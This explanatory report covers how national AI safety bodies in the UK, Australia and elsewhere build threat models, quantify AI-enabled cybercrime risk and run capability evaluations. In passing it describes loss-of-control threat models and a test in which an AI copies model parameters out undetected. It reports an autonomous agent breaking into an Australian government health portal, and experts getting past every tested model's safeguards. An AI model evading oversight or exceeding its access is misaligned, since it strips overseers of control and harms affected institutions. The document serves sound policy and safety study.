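# Threat modelling in national AI safety bodies: tracking present risks, anticipating future ones and acting early

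## What national AI safety bodies are asked to do

A national AI safety body is a government organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI and advises ministers, officials and regulators on them. It usually has no regulatory powers. The UK founded the first in November 2023. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Most of these bodies' work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

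Governments want these bodies to track the harm that AI systems already cause, for example through fraud or the making of child sexual abuse images. They also want warning of harm that later systems may cause, such as help with a biological weapon, or a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The bodies can track present harm through victims, complaints and police records, but no such evidence exists for harm that has not happened yet. A threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, can connect the two tasks by showing which steps towards a future harm are measurable today.

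### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the institute's original mission, which was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast and unexpected advances in AI. The institute took over the research team of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced that April. Its three functions were to test advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and share information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The government said a state body should do the testing because developers tested their own models to no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. It added that national security tests also require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

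The government hoped that the institute's tests would help others make better decisions and serve as an "early warning system" for some of the most serious risks. The institute has never been a regulator, and it has never had the role of deciding whether a company may release a model or declaring systems safe.

The founding paper's testing priorities cover both present and future harms. The government listed privacy harms, biased outputs and psychological effects among the societal impacts of existing systems. It expected these harms to grow as AI spread, and proposed to study them partly after release, using usage data and incident reports. It described loss of control as a danger that might arrive with more autonomous systems, and proposed to test for abilities that could contribute to it, such as deceiving a human operator or making copies of itself. Misuse by criminals and weapon-makers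 was both a present and a future risk. The government conceded that the safeguards of 2023 could not stop a determined misuser, and thought the risk could rise as systems improved.

On 14 February 2025 a new government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the new name to risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home office, the interior ministry, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. His statement is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things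 to test.

Present harm stayed in the mandate, but more narrowly, mostly as crime. A written statement to Parliament ten days after the renaming (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025) covered both the "security risks of today" and "the risks of tomorrow". The latter included some that might come from AI models themselves rather than from people misusing them.

The institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government broke up in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector. The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, whom the Cabinet Office supports, and put the people who test AI for danger in the same department as the people who promote its adoption.

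The AI Security Institute's official page now gives its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and adds that it develops and tests mitigations. The institute's *About* page describes tests of leading systems before and after launch. Its examples of research areas include cyber misuse, the strength of safeguards, whether models behave as intended, how well they could evade control, and their influence on people's views. None of these examples involves keeping an ongoing count of harm in Britain. The institute's founding paper had suggested a process for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use. Nearly three years later, in October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would look at how to identify and report serious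 AI incidents and near misses, possibly through a cyber security bill.

The institute can test models before release only if companies choose to share them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that no law obliges companies to do so, and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, and by 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation of models again. Losing access for 17 days matters more for a body meant to give early warning than for one that only counts past harm.

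The institute can always advise, including at the highest level. On 30 November 2026 it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. That day The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The institute thereby connected both halves of its mandate, basing a warning about later systems on a measured weakness in today's methods.

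### Australia's AI Safety Institute

Australia came later and wrote both tasks into its mandate more explicitly. Ministers Ayres and Charlton (2025) announced the new body on 25 November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promising that it would evaluate emerging AI capabilities and support timely action on potential risks. *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' National AI Plan, then distinguished "upstream AI risks" from "downstream AI harms" and assigned both to the institute. Upstream risks are the capabilities of models, and the ways of building and training them, that can create or amplify harm. Downstream harms are the effects people may experience when someone uses an AI system.

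The division between upstream and downstream only roughly matches the one between future and present risks. A flaw in how a company trained a model can be causing harm today, and a downstream harm can be new and still growing. But a warning about a harm that has no victims yet has to come mainly from upstream evidence.

Australia’s AI Safety Institute's *About us* lists three goals:

- to analyse and test new AI models and applications
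- to support regulators and agencies in responding to emerging AI risks and harms
- to shape safe AI development, deployment and international governance in Australia's interests

The institute also promises, under a single heading on the page, to monitor "real‑world harms and emerging risks". It commits to following how Australians use AI and learning how the technology affects families, communities and businesses. Part of this is still in the future tense: the institute "will gain" insights into those effects.

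Ministerial briefings released under freedom-of-information law show how officials planned to organise the work. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) describes a branch of the department with four teams. An Emerging AI Risks team tracks AI developments, upstream risks and downstream harms together. On paper, then, the same people watch present harm and look for future risk, which is unusual. A technical team tests advanced systems, and an advisory team counsels agencies and regulators and deals with the intelligence community. A regulatory engagement team handles requests from across government and checks whether agencies have carried out the measures they are responsible for.

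According to the February 2026 briefing, the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body, has no statutory powers", and offers no advisory service to the public. The separate National AI Centre turns the institute's findings into guidance for business. The ministers' announcement had gone further, promising that the institute would have the capability to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law. The National AI Plan reconciles the two statements by having the institute give technical advice to existing regulators, who keep their powers in their own fields and report gaps in the law back to it.

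Officials expected the institute to be operational from April 2026. On 22 July, Fraser (2026) still described the appointment of its general manager as recent. An autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June, but the government did not learn of it until September.

Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported on 10 November that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese planned a regulator to enforce legal standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country. Companies would have to identify and manage serious risks, maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, and notify the government quickly of incidents. They would face financial penalties, but the government had not yet announced the amounts. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department is responsible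 for drafting national AI standards, and Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that legislation was expected in early 2027. Until a law passes, the institute can test, monitor and advise, but it has no power to compel companies to act.

### Other bodies and the international network

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the British institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Those six institutes differ in which organisation houses them and in how much testing they do themselves.

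The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, as Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute* also records. It tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers and does not regulate them. However, formal powers are a poor guide to influence here. The White House request of September 2026, which had no British equivalent, put American reviews ahead of British ones.

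Japan placed its institute in a government information-technology agency in 2024. The institute's early work included guidance on testing AI systems and on deliberately attacking them to find weak points. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University the same year, with an emphasis on testing methods. Canada set up its institute in November 2024 under the federal innovation department, chiefly to conduct and fund research. All three were founded to research and advise, without power to give orders to companies, and their original remits did not centre on tracking harm in everyday use.

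Unlike the British and Australian institutes, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents from developers, evaluate models and impose fines, and it set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the office, which gives it a legal claim to some monitoring data. The British and Australian institutes depend on what companies and other agencies choose to share.

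An international network links these bodies. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names, while Australia's name includes it. Australia was a founding member of the network, before it had its own institute. According to Australia's AI Safety Institute, the network runs joint testing exercises. Australia has taken part in exercises on how countries test general-purpose models, how AI works in different languages, and the risks of AI agents, including data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions with little human supervision.) The exercises aim to make measurement more accurate, but they do not count harm in the participating countries,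 so the network supports the bodies' mandate to test AI systems much more than their mandate to monitor harm.

### The basic terms

These bodies use the term *threat model* for a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, the steps that would lead to it, and the obstacles to those steps. In a house burglary, for example, someone chooses an empty house, gets through the front door, finds the valuables and leaves before a neighbour calls the police. The lock and the neighbour are obstacles. One such sequence of steps is a *threat pathway*, and the same threat model may include another that starts at the back window.

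A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI model can do on tasks chosen to represent steps in a threat pathway. It is like a locksmith clamping a common lock in a vice and checking whether a new electric lock pick opens it. *Uplift* is how much better a person performs with the AI model than with other tools alone. To measure the lock pick's uplift, the locksmith would give it to one group of beginners, give another group a screwdriver and some online videos, and compare how many in each group get the door open. The pick might open the lock in the vice and still provide little uplift, because the lock was easy to force anyway.

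An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke its limits, even if breaking them did no harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a failed attempt by the system to break its limits.

Burglaries in the police records are a *lagging indicator* because they count harm that has already occurred. A *leading indicator* changes before the harm occurs. Sales of the lock pick or the number of scratched locks might be leading indicators, but whether either gives any warning depends on the threat model behind it. If the burglars in that town come in through the windows, sales of lock picks predict very little.

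## How a threat model is built and what it can show

### Origins in computer security

Software engineers developed threat modelling to find the weaknesses in a system before attackers did. Adam Shostack, a security engineer whose 2014 book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* is a standard text, organises the work around four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
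4. Did we do a good job?

Engineers usually answer "what are we working on?" with a diagram of the system's components, the data that flows between them, and the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different levels of privilege. The blog post *AI Risk Assessment via Threat Modelling* lists what to include for an AI system, such as the training data, the model, the process for retraining it and any outside software it depends on.

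The engineers then go through the diagram and list possible attacks. A checklist helps them think of attacks they might otherwise miss. One such checklist is STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999 and which is named after the initials of the six threats it covers: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For a hospital's booking system, an engineer would ask whether someone could log in as a doctor, alter a record, deny having done so, read another patient's file, take the site offline, or turn a patient's account into an administrator's.

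An attack tree shows how single attacks combine. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised the technique in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below are ways of reaching it. Some branches are alternatives. For example, an intruder can read a patient's file by stealing a doctor's password or by exploiting a flaw in the website. Other branches must all succeed, since the stolen password may be useless without the doctor's phone. If two unrelated steps have a 10% and a 20% chance of success, an attacker who needs both has a 10% × 20% = 2% chance. If either step is enough and the attacker can try both, the chance is 10% + 20% − 2% = 28%.

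A company can answer "did we do a good job?" by attacking its own system. A government has to compare its threat model with what criminals and AI systems actually do, because it cannot attack a whole country as a test.

### From one system to a whole society

A national AI safety body has to consider many possible attackers, thousands of possible victims and AI models that change every few months, so it has no single system to diagram. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, when they tried to estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime. The team, led by the French non-profit SaferAI, decided against drawing an attack tree for one typical company network because one network could not represent the variety of real ones, data at that level of detail is sparse, and experts would have had to estimate an unmanageable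 number of probabilities. The team instead used broader steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 goals, such as getting into a network, moving between machines and stealing data.

A threat model on this scale still contains a sequence of steps, but it needs more around them. For gangs that extort money from public bodies, it would cover:

- the actor: how many gangs there are, and their skills, money and time
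- the aim: a ransom, which makes some victims more attractive than others
- the steps: from finding a weak computer to collecting the payment
- the bottlenecks: the steps that are hardest or most expensive for the gang
- the defences: security software, but also backups, staff training and the police
- the scale of harm: how many victims there are, how much each loses, and whether they can recover

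The description of the actor affects the rest of the threat model. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The lowest level is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The middle level is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and the highest is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. AI that writes convincing emails might help the amateur a great deal but the state hardly at all.

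Developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated when they test models for misuse, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang proposes describing each potential attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Developers would fix the profile before running a test, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Without a profile, a result such as "the model gives useful help" has no clear meaning, because the same help may be useless to a beginner with a free weekend but save a funded laboratory a year of work.

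Zhang wrote mainly for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can do none of these things, so it has to consider every plausible attacker before release. The taxonomy is a master's project that draws on existing research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. It offers a shared vocabulary, but a government cannot use a profile to work out how many people fit it.

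Help from AI would matter most at bottlenecks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks in cyber-attacks. Rodriguez's team drew on more than 12,000 real incidents that involved AI, and defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources. They then measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps.

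Britain's AI Security Institute also looks for bottlenecks. *Our Research Agenda* describes threat models of crime that the institute's staff build with the Home Office, the police and national security partners. They plan to break each model down into its "load bearing activities", where help from AI would significantly raise the risk. For cyber-attacks, the institute defines what an AI model would have to be able to do in each scenario and how expert its user would need to be, which gives staff a list of things to test.

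Human adversaries who misuse AI adapt to defences. If a council repairs its web server, a gang may buy a stolen password instead. Strengthening one step therefore prevents less harm than a simple chain of steps would imply, unless every route to the goal passes through that step.

### Threat models without an attacker

Loss of control involves no criminal with a known aim, so the AI Security Institute maps it with two techniques from the nuclear and aviation industries. In one of them, fault tree analysis, engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. If the event is an AI agent that keeps running after its operator orders it to stop, one combination might be that the agent can access a second computer and nobody is monitoring that computer.

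The other technique, system-theoretic process analysis, treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers diagram who controls what and which information each controller receives, then ask how a command could be missing, mistaken or late. Harm can occur even when every component works as its designers intended. For example, a supervisor who sees only an AI system's summaries of its own work may approve a harmful action.

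The institute then breaks a worrying capability into smaller ones and builds tests for each. For self-replication, it built 50 tasks. In one, the AI system has to copy a model's parameters out of a computer while doing a legitimate job, without another AI system detecting it. This threat model also depends on whether an AI system that could escape oversight would try to. That is an open question, whereas a gang's motive for extortion is obvious, so the institute also studies models' propensity to take such actions.

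Threat models for loss of control are much harder to quantify than those for crime. For crime, analysts can estimate how much harm occurs without AI and then ask what AI adds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that loss of control has no such baseline. A fault tree can still show which safeguards would have to fail together, but past events give little basis for estimating how often they would.

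#### Failures among interacting agents

Harm can also arise when several AI agents interact, even if nobody intends it and no single agent escapes control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 August, sets out how such failures develop and who could stop them. It was the first publication from Australia's institute, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation.

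Their causal model has three stages. A *risk factor* is a condition that makes failure more likely, a *failure mode* is a specific way the system fails, and a *consequence* is the resulting harm. Prevention controls act before the failure, and recovery controls limit the harm once a failure is under way. Both depend on foundational controls, such as reliable records of which agent did what. Assurance activities address a form of Shostack's fourth question by checking that the controls work.

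This model need not include an attacker. Suppose one company's agent orders more stock whenever a supplier's prices rise, because it predicts a shortage, and the supplier's agent raises prices whenever orders rise. Each follows a sensible rule, but together they can push orders and prices up without limit. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the fault. Reid and colleagues argue that failures of this kind cannot be traced to individual agents, so governance has to address the system of interacting agents.

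They sort these systems by how much common governance the agents share:

| Setting | Who governs the agents | Who can act on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules, for example in a marketplace | The organisations together, through those rules |
| Open environments | No central authority; agents meet on public infrastructure | Often no single organisation; controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action |

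Reid and colleagues find that some familiar controls carry over from human organisations, such as giving each worker only the permissions the job requires and having different people request and approve a payment. Others fail because agents differ from employees. A fault can spread faster than a person can intervene, a thousand copies of one agent can make the same mistake at once, and the threat of dismissal does not deter an agent. The department's *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), an earlier study by the same institute, identified six failure modes within a single environment, including cascading communication breakdowns and shared blind spots.

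Most of this concerns the near future. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few had deliberately connected agents across business functions. Systems with several agents mostly passed tasks from one agent to the next, with little back-and-forth. The report therefore gives the Australian government an early account of the problem, particularly the risks that no existing organisation is positioned to control. It covers a selection of failures, makes no policy recommendations and leaves out single-agent failures, which also remain unsolved.

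### A worked example: extortion of public bodies

Suppose that criminal groups break into the computers of councils, hospitals and schools, steal or lock their files, and demand money. All the numbers in this example are invented. The expected yearly loss is:

groups × attempts per group × success rate × loss per success

With 200 groups that each make ten attempts a year, a success rate of 2% and a loss of £1 million per success, this gives:

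200 × 10 × 2% × £1m = £40m

Now suppose that AI brings in new groups and makes attacks more effective, so that there are 400 groups with a success rate of 3%:

400 × 10 × 3% × £1m = £120m

The loss triples because the two changes multiply, even though no input more than doubles. The increase in groups alone would have raised the loss to £80 million, and the higher success rate alone would have raised it to £60 million.

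| Input | Today | Later | Evidence for today's value | What the later value depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 400 | Police and intelligence estimates, websites where gangs name victims | How many people AI draws into this crime, and how many the police arrest |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 10 | Weak, because victims miss or do not report many failed attempts | Whether AI lets a group run more attacks at once |
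| Success rate | 2% | 3% | Weak, for the same reason | How much AI helps at the bottlenecks, and how fast defences improve |
| Loss per success | £1m | £1m | Victims' repair bills and ransom payments | Whether groups choose richer victims, and whether victims keep better backups |

A government needs the four separate inputs to forecast losses, because AI could change each one by a different amount and for a different reason. It doesn't need them all to work out today's loss if it can count the successful attacks and add up the bills. In the example, that implies 40 successful attacks a year and a total of £40 million.

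They also help with choosing a response. Arrests reduce the number of groups, software repairs reduce the success rate, and backups reduce the loss per success. If better backups halved the loss per success, the later total would fall from £120 million to £60 million, even if the number of successful attacks stayed the same. Tests of AI models can help estimate the later success rate, but not how many more people would take up extortion.

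### Quantified risk models

SaferAI's researchers have tried to fill in the same formula with real data. Their method has six steps: choose the scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the harm without AI, choose measurable indicators of AI capability, ask experts how each capability level would change the estimates, and combine the answers. The cyber study applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.

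In one scenario, skilled groups of about ten people attack businesses with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. They steal and encrypt files, then demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues estimated that, without useful AI help, there would be 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% success rate and a loss of about $0.8 million per success. Multiplying these gives a total loss of about $102 million a year.

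The success rate comes from nine steps that the attackers might fail:

| Step | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finding the valuable systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering sensitive files | 90% | 75–95% |
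| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Sending the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting files and disrupting work | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the middle column gives a 6.4% chance that the attacker completes all nine steps. No single step is very unlikely to succeed, but the attacker usually fails at one of them. Running malicious code is the hardest step in the baseline, so it is one place where help from AI could make a large difference.

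The estimate of 200 attempts shows how little is known about attacks that fail. The researchers calculated 150 from the working time of a ten-person gang and 350 from the number of successful attacks per criminal. They got 400 by assuming that a gang needs about one ransom a month to stay motivated. For both 350 and 400, they assumed a success rate of about 10%, so they worked out the number of attempts partly from a success rate and then multiplied it by a success rate. The data are more informative about the number of successful attacks than about the number of attempts or the success rate.

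To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. For each selected task, they asked experts to suppose that it was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate how the inputs would change. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers and answered again. They gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

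Because expert time was limited, the study used human estimates for only one of its nine scenarios, ransomware. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who took part each had to make 50 estimates for that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. The increases in total risk based on the human estimates were sometimes more than ten times as large as those based on the model's. If the same bias affected the other scenarios, their results are too low.

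In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss. The increase came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios and from a higher success rate or greater damage in others, so a body that watched only one of the four inputs could miss it. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the AI systems they describe are now more than a year old.

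### Risk modelling in developers' frameworks

Developers have more information about their own models than any government, so national bodies could build on developers' risk modelling. After the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to identify and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

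The median score for risk identification, which includes modelling how a risk turns into harm, was 16%. A developer that adopted the best practices of all twelve would have scored 47% in that category. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

Stelling and colleagues based these marks on whether a written commitment existed, but a company may do more or less than it writes down. The scoring also follows a risk-management framework by Campos and others. Campos co-wrote both the assessment and SaferAI's quantified models, so the criteria unsurprisingly reward this kind of modelling. But the gap on unknown risks is too large for the choice of criteria to explain easily, and it leaves national bodies to search for dangers that developers have not promised to look for.

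The usual framework sets a capability threshold, which means the developer adds certain safeguards if a model passes a certain test. Murray and colleagues object that this scheme doesn't measure the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it. In the invented extortion example, a threshold might show that the success rate is about to rise from 2% to 3%, but not whether the loss will be £60 million or £120 million, because that depends on the number of groups.

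### Where the method goes wrong

A threat model's most serious errors may be omissions. The types of attacker, target and attack in SaferAI's methodology paper combine to give 560 possible scenarios, of which the cyber study modelled nine. The researchers reasonably removed unrealistic and near-identical combinations, but they also favoured attacks that had often happened before, which suits a study of known crime better than a search for new dangers. They acknowledge that they cannot model a wholly new kind of attack in the same way. Multiplying today's number of attackers by the effect of AI would give zero, because no one yet carries out such attacks.

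A threat model can also omit routes to harm within a scenario. The ransomware model covers only attacks through flawed software, which the researchers put at about 29% of the total. Stolen passwords account for a similar share. If AI made stolen passwords easier to use and gangs switched to them, losses from ransomware could rise without changing this model's estimate. Adding detail does not solve this problem, as Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper, because a modeller using a finer breakdown has to specify particular routes and will inevitably miss some that an expert making one broad estimate might have considered. But broad estimates don't show how the harm would occur, so they give evaluators less to test.

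Another error is to treat connected steps as independent. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time. If they are unrelated, an attacker passes both 25% of the time. But if success at both depends on whether anyone at the council is reading the security alerts, an attacker who passes one will nearly always pass the other, and the chance of passing both is close to 50%. Murray and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking experts how likely each step was *given* success at the previous one. This method is sound if an attacker must pass every earlier step to reach the next, but they acknowledge that real attackers vary the order and repeat some steps.

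The four main inputs are also connected. In the invented example, the success rate rose to 3% for all 400 groups. If the 200 newcomers were beginners who succeeded only 1% of the time, while the established groups still reached 3%, there would be 60 + 20 = 80 successes and the loss would be £80 million, not £120 million. Defenders may also respond to a wave of attacks. SaferAI's researchers leave this response out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, an assumption that raises the estimates.

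Multiplying estimates can also make a guess look like a measurement. Suppose each of the four inputs behind the £40 million could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the true loss could be as low as £2.5 million or as high as £640 million. Unrelated errors partly cancel, but the likely range would still be about £10 million to £160 million, which includes the £120 million forecast for later. A government could not tell from the totals alone whether the danger had grown. The claim that losses would triple is more reliable, because a mistake in the loss per success changes both totals by the same factor. Comparisons between two runs of the same model therefore generally deserve more trust than either total.

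Real estimates are even less certain. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts gave a most likely loss of $103 million a year, with a 5% chance that it was below $8.8 million and a 5% chance that it was above $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much. Comparing losses with and without AI can also mislead if the estimating method changes between the two runs. In two of the nine scenarios, the expected loss fell when attackers gained AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI estimator, which predicted that the tools would hinder attackers. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's and left out some of the very large losses that had raised the baseline average. Human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value for the AI-assisted case that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

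These errors will come to light only if someone compares the model with events. The SaferAI researchers made two modest checks. They sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. They also scaled up their ransom estimate to cover about 3,000 criminals and got $600 million a year, compared with a reported $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. This agreement supports the rough size of the baseline, but it doesn't show that each input is right or test the estimated effect of AI.

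Testing that effect is harder because little data links actual harm to the use of AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, since the lack of recent attacks limits how high a credible estimate for the present can be. For cybercrime, Murray and colleagues suggest comparing forecasts with yearly losses and revising a model if it predicts a tenfold rise that doesn't appear. But yearly losses also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The security company Sophos found that the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. A fall of that size could hide a doubling in the number of successful attacks. A fairer check would compare each input with a forecast that the modellers wrote down before the figures came in.

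## What tests of AI models reveal about coming risks

In the invented extortion example, the attackers' success rate rose from 2% to 3%. A national AI safety body can run capability evaluations, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done since November 2023, to look for signs of such a rise before there are victims.

### From a step to a test

Evaluators need a task whose result they can check. Suppose they want to test whether a model can find the valuable systems in a council's network. They can build a small network, hide a short piece of text (a "flag") on the computer that matters, and tell the model to fetch it. The model either returns the right text or fails.

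They also have to keep the conditions the same for every model, including the instructions, the software tools and the budget of tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. A difference in scores then probably reflects a difference between the models. What evaluators hold constant and what they compare depends on the type of test:

| Type of test | Held constant | Compared |
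|---|---|---|
| Question set | The questions and the marking scheme | A model's score with that of human experts or earlier models |
| Short practical task | The task, the tools and the token budget | Models' success rates at each level of difficulty |
| Expert probing of safeguards | The kind of forbidden request and the standard for success | The time an expert needs to get past each system's safeguards |
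| Simulated network | The network, the starting access, the goal and the budget | How far each model gets, and how often it finishes |
| Uplift study | The task and the time limit; random assignment balances people's prior skill | People who have an AI model with people who have only the internet |

Question sets are cheap to run but cover little of a threat pathway. Simulated networks and uplift studies cover much more, but evaluators run them less often because they are expensive.

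The main statistic in AISI's pre-release tests is a pass rate, which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. This rate rises with the number of attempts. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts. The 83% figure is more relevant when a criminal can easily retry, and the 30% figure when a first failure would alert the victim.

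### Questions, practical tasks and expert probing

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 models and is the baseline for 2026 results. Its biology and chemistry tests each have more than 280 open-ended questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than the biologists' average, which works out to a score of roughly 61%. Other AI models mark many of these answers, and AISI is still working on how to check their marking.

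Knowing the answer to a question is only a small part of laboratory work, so AISI also asks models to write full instructions for experiments. Markers score the instructions out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. Models first produced feasible instructions in late 2024, and laboratory trials of a selection confirmed that the instructions could work.

In cybersecurity, the short practical tasks have four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a technical person with little security knowledge to expert tasks, which usually require ten years' experience. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of tasks at the second level, apprentice. Two years later, the best models completed half. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed 73% of expert tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI's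 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records that the model had up to 50 million tokens per attempt at the harder levels. Earlier tests often allowed 2.5 million, so part of the gain may come from the higher token limit.

AISI's specialists test a system's defences by posing as attackers and recording how long they need to make it answer requests that its developer has forbidden. For requests related to biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes with one system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. By the time of the Trends Report, they had succeeded with every system they tested. The report also compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. A government therefore can't assume that more capable models will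 have better safeguards. AISI attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort each developer puts into defences.

AISI published two biology studies in October 2026 that also tested defences. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools withhold part of the design, in some cases to limit misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether general-purpose coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. As agents get better at this, withholding part of the design offers less protection. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examines open-weight models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. Filtering was effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily last when someone else trained the model further.

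### Simulated networks

Short tasks that test one skill don't show whether a model can combine many skills and recover from mistakes, as an attacker has to. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours.

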